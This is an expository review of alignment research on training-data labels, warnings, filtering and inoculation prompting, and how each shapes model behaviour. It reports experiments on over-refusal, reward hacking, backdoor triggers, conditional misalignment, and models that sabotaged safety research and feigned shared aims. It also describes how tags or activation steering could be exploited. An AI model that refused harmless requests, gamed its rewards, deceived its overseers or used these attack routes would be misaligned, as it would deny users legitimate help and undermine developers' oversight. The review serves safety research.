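They found no loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful. But when Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) later tested the released model, SafeLM, in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, it refused 33.2% of harmless prompts, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for their own models. Fine-tuning SafeLM's base model on their dialogues cut its refusal rate to 17.3%, but attacks then succeeded more often.

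### When to start

Several of the same researchers then tested when to introduce the tags and rewritten data. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. For three models, they added the tags and rewritten data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, using only safe text before that point. A fourth model was trained only on safe text.

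With the modified search, starting immediately was best. With ordinary sampling, models that started at 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest before any fine-tuning, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Starting at 20% or 60% also gave the best resistance to automatically optimised attack prompts. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 0% or 20% was best.

Sam and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. The earlier the interventions began, the better these classifiers separated safe text from harmful text, especially when the data included tags. Early tagging therefore improved recognition of harmful text, which the search relies on, but it did not produce the safest text when the model sampled freely.

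### Naming the source

The tag can record where a text came from, so nobody has to label documents as toxic. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the web address of each document's source in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%.

They then sampled 4,096 short texts from a 1.6-billion-parameter model and scored their toxicity with Detoxify. Putting Wikipedia's address in front made toxicity several times lower than in an ordinary model with no address. The address also reduced toxicity in the ordinary model, whose training text included such addresses only by chance, but the reduction was smaller. Part of the effect may be a change of genre, since encyclopedia articles rarely contain insults.

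The address also affected accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses, such as one for a quiz site, also raised accuracy.

This study also measured the effect of leaving out the tag at test time. A model trained with addresses in front of every document averaged 50.3% on ten tasks when tested without them, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. Using untagged text for the last 10% of training raised the score to 56.7%. With a safety tag, that untagged text would also have to be harmless.

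Replacing the addresses with random strings gave the same 56.7%, as long as each source kept its own string. For general ability, the tag only needs to group similar documents together. Wang and Li's results with swapped "correct" and "incorrect" labels in mathematics support the same conclusion. Gao and colleagues did not report toxicity for the random strings, but anyone using them would at least need to know which string belonged to a reputable source.

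### Adding toxic text on purpose

If a model benefits from having seen harmful text, a developer might deliberately include more of it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus untagged 4chan posts, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total.

They argue that a network often stores a concept as a direction in its activations, and that some directions must overlap when there are more concepts than dimensions. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, so suppressing toxicity also damages those concepts. In a toy network with twelve features and four dimensions, the direction for a rare feature overlapped less with the others as its share of the data grew.

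In the language models, simple classifiers found toxicity slightly easier to detect from the activations when the training text included 4chan. To use this, the researchers found the toxicity direction in the 30 attention heads where detection was most accurate, and shifted the activations away from it while the model wrote. (Attention heads are the parts of the network that carry information between tokens.)

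The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% toxic text, which gave the best results. The prompts come from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, where higher means more damage to the model.

| Correction | ToxiGen, clean | ToxiGen, 10% toxic | RealToxicity, clean | RealToxicity, 10% toxic | Loss, clean | Loss, 10% toxic |
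|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Before correction, the model trained on toxic text was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every correction in the table. The DPO result matters most for developers because DPO used general preference pairs and needed no access to the model's activations during use. Ordinary fine-tuning gained much less, with ToxiGen toxicity falling only from 39.3 to 37.6.

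The advantage of steering is smaller after accounting for the damage it does. Medium steering of the toxic model and strong steering of the clean one do about the same damage, with losses of 2.85 and 2.88. At these settings, the toxic model is far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

Li and colleagues also tested an earlier method that tags each sentence in words as toxic or non-toxic, then prompts the model for a non-toxic one. Toxicity was 19.0 on ToxiGen, less than half the clean model's score, but 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, almost unchanged. The prompts in RealToxicityPrompts are unfinished sentences chosen because they lead models to write toxic text. As with the list of email addresses, a strong cue in the prompt seems to have overridden the label.

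Beyond 10% toxic text, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. Strong steering also gave only partial protection against optimised attack prompts, cutting their success rate from 80% to 46% for the clean model and from 82% to 38.5% for the toxic one. The gap between the two steered models was 15 prompts out of 200.

### Comments in place of tags

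The largest of these tests used written comments instead of tags. Minder and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, of which 5.5% came from documents that a classifier had rated harmful. Another model inserted a short first-person comment into each harmful document and into an equal amount of harmless text. In each comment, it judged the passage up to that point against a written list of values. A special token marked the comment as coming from the assistant. The 3-billion-parameter models trained on both the documents and the comments.

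The researchers compared this with ordinary pretraining, with filtering, and with adding comments only at the end of pretraining. The models trained with comments from the start did best on four-option questions in which one option complied with the list of values. In moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, they also chose the risky option 18 points less often than models with ordinary pretraining. In smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, that difference was only about 2 points.

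Part of the gain depended on learning to write the harmful text. In the smaller models, the researchers kept the comments but removed the loss on the harmful documents, so the models read these documents without learning to produce them. Their scores on the values questions fell almost to the level of ordinary pretraining. Commenting on only harmful or only harmless documents also weakened the results.

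These two tests compare the probabilities a model gives to fixed options, so they measure something closer to recognition than to avoidance. The results differed in the jailbreak tests, in which models write freely in response to harmful requests. All the models trained with comments resisted better than the ordinary and filtered ones, but comments added at the end of pretraining worked at least as well as comments from the start.

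The resistance was also fragile. When the researchers replaced the special assistant token with the plain word "assistant" at test time, refusals fell sharply in every model, and most in those trained with comments. The models' choices in the dilemmas barely changed. Fine-tuning on chemistry lessons raised compliance with one set of harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and training with comments from the start gave no clear protection. Maini and colleagues had found much better resistance to later fine-tuning, though they used mathematics data and pretrained their models differently. Adding one of the earlier safety examples for every twenty chemistry lessons brought compliance back to about 2%.

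### Who controls the tag

A model trained with BAD in front of harmful text learns to write such text when it sees BAD. Korbak and colleagues tested their tagged models only with GOOD in front, so the models' low scores only show how they behave for someone who wants them to behave well.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can enforce this by adding GOOD, blocking BAD and treating anything the user types as ordinary text, even if it spells out the tag. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can start a text with BAD or switch off the modified search. Web addresses offer less protection because they are plain text, so any user who writes the beginning of the prompt can name a disreputable source.

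Clearer internal concepts could help an attacker in the same way. Someone with access to the weights could shift activations towards Li and colleagues' toxicity direction instead of away from it. When Minder and colleagues removed the direction their models used to refuse, the models trained with comments again lost the most resistance to jailbreaks. Minder and colleagues suggest that sharper representations of harm may be easier to find and exploit.

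Filtering avoids this problem only if the model must have seen the harmful text to produce it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats from pretraining gave lasting protection, even against people who tampered with the weights. Filtering toxic text has not given similar protection against toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. The paper suggests that this is because dangerous science requires precise knowledge and insults don't. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words.

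A model may still recognise a subject that was filtered out of its training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), models trained without medical text could still distinguish it from other text, apparently because its tokens were unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity can't separate one removed subject from another, and it is a poor signal of toxicity because most of the words in an abusive sentence also appear in harmless ones. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that models trained on less toxic text became worse at detecting toxicity. Filtering is therefore better for instructions for making a pathogen, while abusive text is a stronger candidate for tagging, provided the developer keeps control of the tag.

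## Wrapping bad code in warnings

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, trained a model on insecure code under the words "DO NOT USE", and the model then wrote the insecure code far more often than before. A developer might have hoped that the warning would teach the model to avoid such code, because a pretrained model has already processed many warnings and can explain what they are for. By contrast, a model has to learn the meaning of a control tag such as BAD during training.

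### Five training sets

SQL injection is a typical security flaw. A program builds a database command by pasting in whatever the user typed, so a user who types part of a command can read or delete other people's data. Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on five training sets. Four mixed clean code with flaws like this, each presenting the flaws in a different way, and the fifth contained only secure code. Enkhbayar then gave the models new requests for database queries, file handling and login code.

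| Training material | Outputs with insecure code | Outputs with warning text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 0% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% | 0% |
| Insecure code under warnings | 76.7% | 100% |
| Prose about the flaws, without code | 33.3% | 12% |
| Indirect mentions, such as stories about hacking | 23.3% | 0% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% | 0% |

Enkhbayar concludes that warnings give essentially no protection, and that developers should treat negative examples in training text as if they were positive. He argues that models learn what text tends to follow a context, but not why that text is there.

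The paper does not give the number of outputs per condition, but all six rates of insecure code are whole numbers of thirtieths: 5, 25, 23, 10, 7 and 3 out of 30. A much larger sample would be unlikely to produce six such rates by chance. (The 12% in the table can't come from 30 outputs, so the sample may have varied.)

If there were 30 outputs per condition, 25 were insecure with unmarked code and 23 with warned code. Fisher's exact test, which Enkhbayar used, then gives a p-value of about 0.75, so there is no evidence of a difference, but also little evidence that the two rates are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 27 percentage points lower with the warning to about 14 points higher, so the experiment could easily have missed a warning effect that prevented a quarter of the insecure outputs.

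The result for prose is just as uncertain, since insecure outputs rose from 5 before training to 10 after it, with a p-value of about 0.23. The rise from 5 to 23 after training on warned code is much too large to be due to chance.

### Learning the code or learning the pair

The warning-trained model put the warning on every output, including the 23% that contained no insecure code. A user who asked for a login function got code headed "DO NOT USE". This odd failure has two different explanations.

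The model may have learned that insecure code is the right answer to such requests, and copied the warning along with it. Or it may have learned to write bad code after a warning, and also to start every answer with the warning. In the second case, the warning works like the tag BAD in front of an answer, and the model often writes bad code because it often writes the warning first.

An experiment could separate these explanations by controlling how the warning-trained model's answers begin. A program would either block warnings in any wording or start each answer with a line such as "Recommended secure version". If the rate of insecure code fell to the 10% to 17% seen without flawed training code, the model had learned to write a warning and insecure code together. If the rate stayed near 77%, the model had learned to write insecure code whether or not a warning came first.

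The model trained on unmarked insecure code would need the same treatment, because a line promising security might make any model write more secure code. If that model still wrote insecure code most of the time and the warning-trained one did not, the warning would have given some protection. The test would need a few hundred outputs per condition. Enkhbayar did not run it, so his results show only that warnings fail when the model is free to write its own.

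### Inside a second model

To find out why the warnings failed, Enkhbayar used a different model, Gemma-2-2B, because researchers had already built sparse autoencoders for it. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, here about 16,000. Many features correspond to something a person can name.

Feature 8684, which an online catalogue associates with code execution, had an activation of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote secure code. Enkhbayar started with 47 features that looked relevant, and 11 of them, including this one, passed a statistical filter meant to keep false discoveries to about 10%.

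He also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, on insecure code without warnings. The probe also classified all the warned outputs as insecure. He infers that the model represents "describing" a flaw and "performing" it in the same way.

The evidence doesn't support that much. Both kinds of output contain insecure code, so a feature for that code should be active in both, and the model could represent the warning in other features. The probe results are even weaker evidence. In a later experiment, the probe gave a confidence of 0.99 that the code was insecure for *safe* outputs that went straight to the code, but only about 0.10 for insecure outputs that began with a phrase like "Here is an example". Enkhbayar calls this a "stealth slip", in which the opening phrase hides the insecure code from the probe. A simpler explanation is that the probe was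 detecting whether the output started with code. If so, its perfect score on the warned outputs is little evidence that it can detect insecure code.

### Attempted repairs

Enkhbayar tried 15 system prompts, which are instructions placed before the user's request. Asking for secure code, assigning the role of a security expert and asking for step-by-step reasoning had no effect. Telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate of insecure code from 7% to 20%, and telling it that its training might be compromised lowered the rate to 0%. Enkhbayar considers the last prompt impractical, because someone must already know about the problem and the model may start refusing too many requests.

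However, these tests started from 7% insecure outputs, not the 76.7% that needed repair, and the paper does not explain the difference. If each prompt again had 30 outputs, 7% is only two insecure outputs, so a safety prompt had little to remove. In that case, the drop to 0% is also weak evidence.

The next attempt set selected features to zero while the model was writing. The insecure rate stayed at 88%, and Enkhbayar suggests that the model could route around the missing features. Setting them to zero during further fine-tuning reduced the rate to 0%, because the weights had to adapt to doing without them, with a modest loss of general coding ability. The paper reports no comparison with the same fine-tuning with the features left active, so the extra training may explain some of the drop. Fine-tuning on secure code had by itself produced a model with a rate of only 10%.

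### False documents with disclaimers

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the missing one, using false facts instead of insecure code. For each fact, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, that treated the fact as true. In one set, professional bakers baked cakes at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot. The researchers then asked the model about the fact directly and had it compare true and false accounts.

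Some models trained on documents that each began with a disclaimer saying that the document was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version of the disclaimer also listed the false parts. The test questions carried no disclaimer, so this experiment, unlike Enkhbayar's, tested what the model had learned without showing it the label.

During training, the disclaimers weakened the model's belief only in blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, and made little or no difference to its belief in plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the model the documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily identified the disclaimers and classified the documents as false.

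This makes the more worrying explanation of the code experiment more plausible, since here the model did learn the content without its label. But it doesn't settle the matter, because a belief about oven temperatures can come up in any conversation about cakes, while a habit of writing insecure code may depend more on how the answer begins.

Another kind of label worked. The researchers put the false facts in a system prompt that said they were false and told the model to pretend otherwise, then trained it on conversations in which an assistant treated them as true. Without the prompt, the model did not treat the facts as true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents helped less. The system prompt gave a reason for writing the false text, which a disclaimer does not.

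### Learning which source to trust

Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and this made no difference to what the model believed. But a model can learn to discount a source if its training data show that the source is often wrong.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, demonstrated this with two random strings as labels. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B in two stages:

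1. The model trained on definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and on separate questions about the aliases. Definitions with the first label always agreed with the answers, so xyz had been a queen. Definitions with the second label never did.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. A third of the definitions had the first label, a third had the second, and a third had a new label. This time all the definitions were correct.

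When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable label. Nothing in the second stage rewarded this, since both kinds of definition were equally easy to predict and there were no questions in that stage. The first stage had changed how much the model learned from each kind of text.

The paper offers two explanations. One is that, after the first stage, training on a reliably labelled definition also improves the model's answers to related questions. Consistent with this, the weight changes for definitions and answers pointed in more similar directions when the label was reliable. The other is that the model stores both reliably and unreliably labelled definitions but mostly retrieves the reliable ones. A probe of the model's activations could not identify which label an alias had carried, so the model probably doesn't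 look up the label when it answers.

The effect was small. It appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, and it weakened with larger training batches. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with the new label than with the reliable one, which the researchers could not explain. The model also learned unreliable definitions to some extent, even in the first stage, where they could only mislead it.

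A side experiment replaced the random labels with the ordinary words "is" and "isn't", and had no first stage to teach their meaning. The model learned "is" statements better than "isn't" statements when asked who an alias was, but not when asked about facts such as the person's country. So plain negation had some effect without special training, but not on questions that required using the information.

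*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) tested whether a model can learn which of two named sources is more reliable. In the training data, two fictitious outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of them, the data also included unattributed statements that matched one outlet's description. The researchers then asked GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, about the other 20. When the unattributed statements matched TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's description in 92% of cases, compared with 60% when they matched both outlets equally often. This only tested whether the model could repeat the more reliable outlet's description. Early attempts to make it act on the description were inconclusive.

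Labels can also help a model use its limited memory for useful facts. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on invented biographies, with seven eighths of the text about people who appeared too rarely to be worth remembering. This junk cut the amount the models stored about the other people by a factor of up to 20. Starting every useful biography with the same special token reduced the loss to a factor of two, and with three times as much training the loss disappeared. The models were given no explanation of the token. The junk was useless rather than false, so the result is about what a model stores and doesn't show whether labels change what it treats as true.

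In these three experiments, other training data showed the model what the label implied. Enkhbayar's training sets gave the model much less help in interpreting the warnings. They included clean code, but the paper describes no examples showing it what to do differently after a warning.

A general understanding of reliability may not be enough for a model to learn from warnings. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much models change their answers when a prompt attributes a claim to a particular source. The size of the change was almost unrelated to the source's reliability (a correlation of 0.03), although the models' own reliability ratings were moderately accurate (0.41). The study tested prompts rather than training, but here too the models could judge a source without using that judgement.

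### Documents about cheating

A developer could also describe bad behaviour without giving examples. Enkhbayar tried this with prose about security flaws, but the result was unclear. Researchers at Anthropic ran a larger test with reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports preliminary results from training models on two sets of invented documents. One set describes Claude as always cheating when it can, and the other describes it as never cheating. Both discuss reward hacking at length, with similar vocabulary, but neither demonstrates it. The researchers continued pretraining several internal models of different sizes, and a base version of Claude Haiku, on one set or the other. They then gave the models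 tasks designed to elicit cheating, such as exaggerating in a product review.

| Model | Before | After "Claude cheats" | After "Claude never cheats" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest internal model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The second-largest internal model did not cheat more after the first set, and the smallest did not cheat less after the second. Even so, the results for the more capable models count against Enkhbayar's view that models learn only which words go together. The two sets shared most of their vocabulary but had opposite effects, so their claims about Claude must have mattered.

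The reassuring documents also had the side effect of making the largest model reason more often about how to maximise reward. It did so in 2.2% of responses, up from 0.5%, compared with 7.3% after the documents about cheating. Some of the reassuring documents argued that doing what the user wants is the best way to earn reward, which may have led the model to think about reward.

The researchers then trained the Haiku models further. After training that rewarded only correct formatting, the model that had learned about cheating tried to overwrite the tests that graded its code in 0.09% of attempts, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary model. More realistic training, either on example conversations or by reinforcement learning for helpful, honest and harmless replies, reduced that rate to about zero. It also removed the increase in deception, except for a small rise in deceptive reasoning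 under one version of the reinforcement learning.

Milder effects sometimes survived further training. Models trained on the first set of documents still cheated slightly more on the tempting tasks, though some of these differences may be noise. The benefit of the second set survived reinforcement learning but not training on conversations. In another experiment, models rarely reasoned about reward after training on conversations, but once reinforcement learning began to reward cheating, such reasoning became much more common in the models trained on the cheating documents. A model that looks normal could therefore still respond differently to later training.

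Later work found less lasting influence. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) trained models about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs behaved either well or badly, then gave them reasoning training without any safety training. The documents still affected answers to multiple-choice questions about similar stories, but more realistic chat and agent tests showed no consistent difference between models trained on good behaviour and those trained on bad. On one test of concern for human welfare, the model trained on stories of bad behaviour did better. The researchers suggest that any discussion of alignment failures may make the subject more prominent for the model, whether the AIs in the stories behave well or badly.

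Jose and Stastny (2026) show in *Shallow Beliefs* that a model's stated views can be misleading. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They wanted to stop later training on cheating from causing broader misbehaviour, such as blackmail or framing a colleague. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning.

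The documents had the opposite effect. When reinforcement learning then rewarded cheating on coding problems, the model learned to cheat faster than one without the documents, and it misbehaved more widely afterwards. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

Other documents did affect what the model learned from cheating. When Jose and Stastny trained it on documents saying that reward hackers judge actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made its ethical reasoning more consequentialist, which didn't happen without those documents. Their explanation is that the model had no earlier link between cheating and consequentialism, so the documents could create one, whereas pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character. They tested only one model and one set of coding problems, and a larger or more specific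 set of documents might have weakened the link with bad character.

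## Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad example can lead to broad misbehaviour, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with code that had security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

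Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a good reason, such as teaching a security class. These models showed no broad misbehaviour on the same tests. The researchers' explanation was that handing over insecure code suggests bad intentions if the user wanted working software, but not if a teacher wanted examples of flaws.

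The replies were identical in both sets, so the requests must have made the difference. Enkhbayar's warnings may have given no clear protection partly because they were in the answer, where the model learned to write them itself. A request for insecure code is in the user's message, so the model doesn't write it, and most users won't ask for insecure code.

### Adding a request to each example

Inoculation prompting turns this observation into a training method. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, trains with the ordinary loss, and leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried it on code that cheats:

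1. They took Python problems, each with one visible test case, and solutions that simply return the value the test expects.
2. They inserted an instruction into each problem, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
3. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on the edited problems and the unchanged cheating solutions.
4. They gave the finished model new problems without the instruction.

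Every solution in the training data cheated. Even so, the model cheated less and solved more problems than one trained on the same solutions without the instruction to cheat. With two of the four instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried, it solved more problems than it had before training. They suggest that the model still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python from the cheating solutions.

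They tested three other faults. One model learned to score restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high score. Another learned from arithmetic problems in which the user's answer was always right, so it confirmed wrong answers too. A third learned to write persuasive but abusive replies to Reddit posts. Instructions that asked for the fault during training reduced it in each case, mostly with little loss of the skill the data was meant to teach.

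The effect depended heavily on the instruction's wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Telling the model to praise the user during training made it praise users less afterwards, but did not make it more likely to correct them. Preliminary experiments also suggested that longer training weakens the protection, perhaps because the model's interpretation of the instruction changes.

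Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, showed that the method can suppress one trait in the training data while the model still learns another. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. If the prompt asked for capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

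They then used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. These contained insecure code, cheating, and merely odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The prompt greatly reduced broad misbehaviour on all three, but the models trained on insecure code still wrote it without being asked. Training with a prompt for malice made the models less malicious by default, just as training with Wichers and colleagues' prompt for cheating reduced cheating.

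A developer therefore has to know which fault the examples contain and be able to describe it, though not always exactly. Tan and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave, and disarmed it with a prompt that described the assistant only as evil when "an unusual token" appeared. Prompts that mentioned evil but no trigger worked much less well.

### Why asking for a fault can reduce it

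Both teams give roughly the same explanation, which is that training changes a model less when the model already gives the text a high probability. Suppose a cheating answer is a single token with a probability of 0.02 after an ordinary request. To raise that to 0.95, training has to increase the token's logit by 6.8 if the other logits stay fixed. If an instruction to cheat has already raised the probability to 0.90, the logit has to increase by only 0.7. The weights then change less, so less carries over to ordinary requests.

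This predicts that the best instructions are those that already make the model misbehave before training. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction elicited the bad behaviour beforehand and how well it prevented the model from learning it, in four of the five cases they checked. The fifth case does not fit the theory well, because none of the instructions made the original Qwen-2-7B cheat, yet several prevented it from learning to. The researchers attribute the failure to the base model's poor instruction following, which explains why the instructions did not elicit cheating but not why they prevented the model from learning it.

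Tan and colleagues tested more directly whether expectation matters. They first trained a small Qwen model to answer in capitals under the name Alice and in Spanish under the name Bob, then trained it on answers that were both capitalised and Spanish. In that second round, the prompt "You are Bob" prevented the spread of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, while "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals. A prompt can apparently work through an association the model learned earlier, though not reliably.

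The same result could also occur if the model learned the bad behaviour in full but only in the presence of the instruction, like a model that has learned to write harmful text after the tag BAD. Either way, it behaves well without the instruction, and the difference appears only when somebody puts the instruction back. Wichers and colleagues found that two of their six models were more likely to misbehave on request after inoculation than after ordinary training on the same data.

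### Permission to cheat

In reinforcement learning, the model finds ways to cheat by itself, without being given examples, and the scoring rewards them. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned to cheat this way on programming tasks also began to sabotage AI safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. When the researchers asked the finished model simple questions, such as what its goals were, half of its responses contained reasoning about such pretence.

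Adding one line to the training prompts largely prevented this. The line was an instruction, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", with the explanation that this would help the developers understand their training tasks. The model still cheated, but it sabotaged and deceived no more than a model that had never learned to cheat. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts the reduction in the wider misbehaviour at 75% to 90%.

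Such an open invitation also encouraged cheating. A milder instruction, that the task was "just to make the grading script pass", limited the wider misbehaviour equally well. Forbidding the cheating made the wider misbehaviour worse, because a model that learned to cheat anyway was also learning to disobey. Anthropic's researchers compare the permission to the rules of a party game in which players have to lie, where lying to a friend is little evidence of how honest a person is.

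Here the label limited what else the model learned from the labelled behaviour, but it did not teach the model to avoid that behaviour. Limiting this spread is still valuable to a developer who can't find every flaw in the scoring. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

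Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed outcomes. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, so the model had to cheat to pass, for example by ending the program before any test ran. When the prompt said that cheating counted as aligned behaviour, the model learned to cheat but scored about the same on their misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication in which Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from such prompts in the models they tested.

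The prompt worked where Jose and Stastny's documents calling reward hacking acceptable had not, perhaps because the prompt was present each time the model cheated, whereas the model had to apply the documents' content later. One of the permission prompts even became unreliable on the model trained on the documents.

### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues looked for conditional misalignment, which is misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. In one experiment, they mixed 3,000 harmless examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Those 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. After ordinary fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked in that format.

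The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a prompt at test time, seven of the ten claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of replies, and the method clearly failed in only one. With the training prompt restored, the other nine claimed to be Hitler almost every time, so their worst-case behaviour was worse than that of models trained without inoculation.

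Other prompts also worked as triggers. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the nine models were unaffected, while others answered as Hitler in 90% of replies. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" triggered the Hitler persona at substantial rates. A model that had learned what the inoculation prompt meant should not respond this way to its opposite, so these models had partly learned to react to the prompt's surface features.

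The broader misbehaviour varied less. The model gave misaligned answers 11% of the time without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the training prompt was used again. A different inoculation prompt, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century might, suppressed the Hitler persona in every run, and only very similar wording brought it back. Dubiński and colleagues say that results from two such different prompts only illustrate the range of possible outcomes.

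GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code requested for teaching gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when the researchers put the same questions inside a note about preparing class materials, the rate rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was only 0.3%. Giving a good reason for the insecure code during training therefore prevented misbehaviour in ordinary conversation, but in GPT-4.1 a mention of teaching could then trigger it.

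Cues can form without any label. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. Many developers would dilute bad examples with good ones without thinking of it as a safety measure, but doing so can make misalignment depend on a hidden cue, as an inoculation prompt can.

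Later training does not reliably remove the misbehaviour either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The misbehaviour almost disappeared in ordinary tests. When told to answer in the form of a Python string, the model still misbehaved at a rate of 0.41%, which is low but which an ordinary safety test would not have suggested.

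These experiments mostly trained models on text from elsewhere, while in Anthropic's reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts. To approximate this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers. With the prompt restored, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's false answers. Similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered misaligned answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including the model's reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Anthropic's models may therefore have weaker hidden conditions than the Hitler models, but this evidence can't rule them out.

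### How much is due to the changed prompt

Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke argued in 2026 that part of the benefit comes from using any fixed prompt in training and a different one afterwards. If the same sentence precedes every example, a model may associate everything it learns with that sentence. Removing the sentence then weakens good and bad habits alike, whatever instruction it contained.

Earlier results suggest that inoculation can also weaken the learning of wanted behaviour. When Tan and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, it also learned capital letters less well. Riché and colleagues list the loss of wanted behaviour among the method's known drawbacks. A developer who measures only the drop in misbehaviour could wrongly conclude that the model has learned selectively when it has learned less overall.

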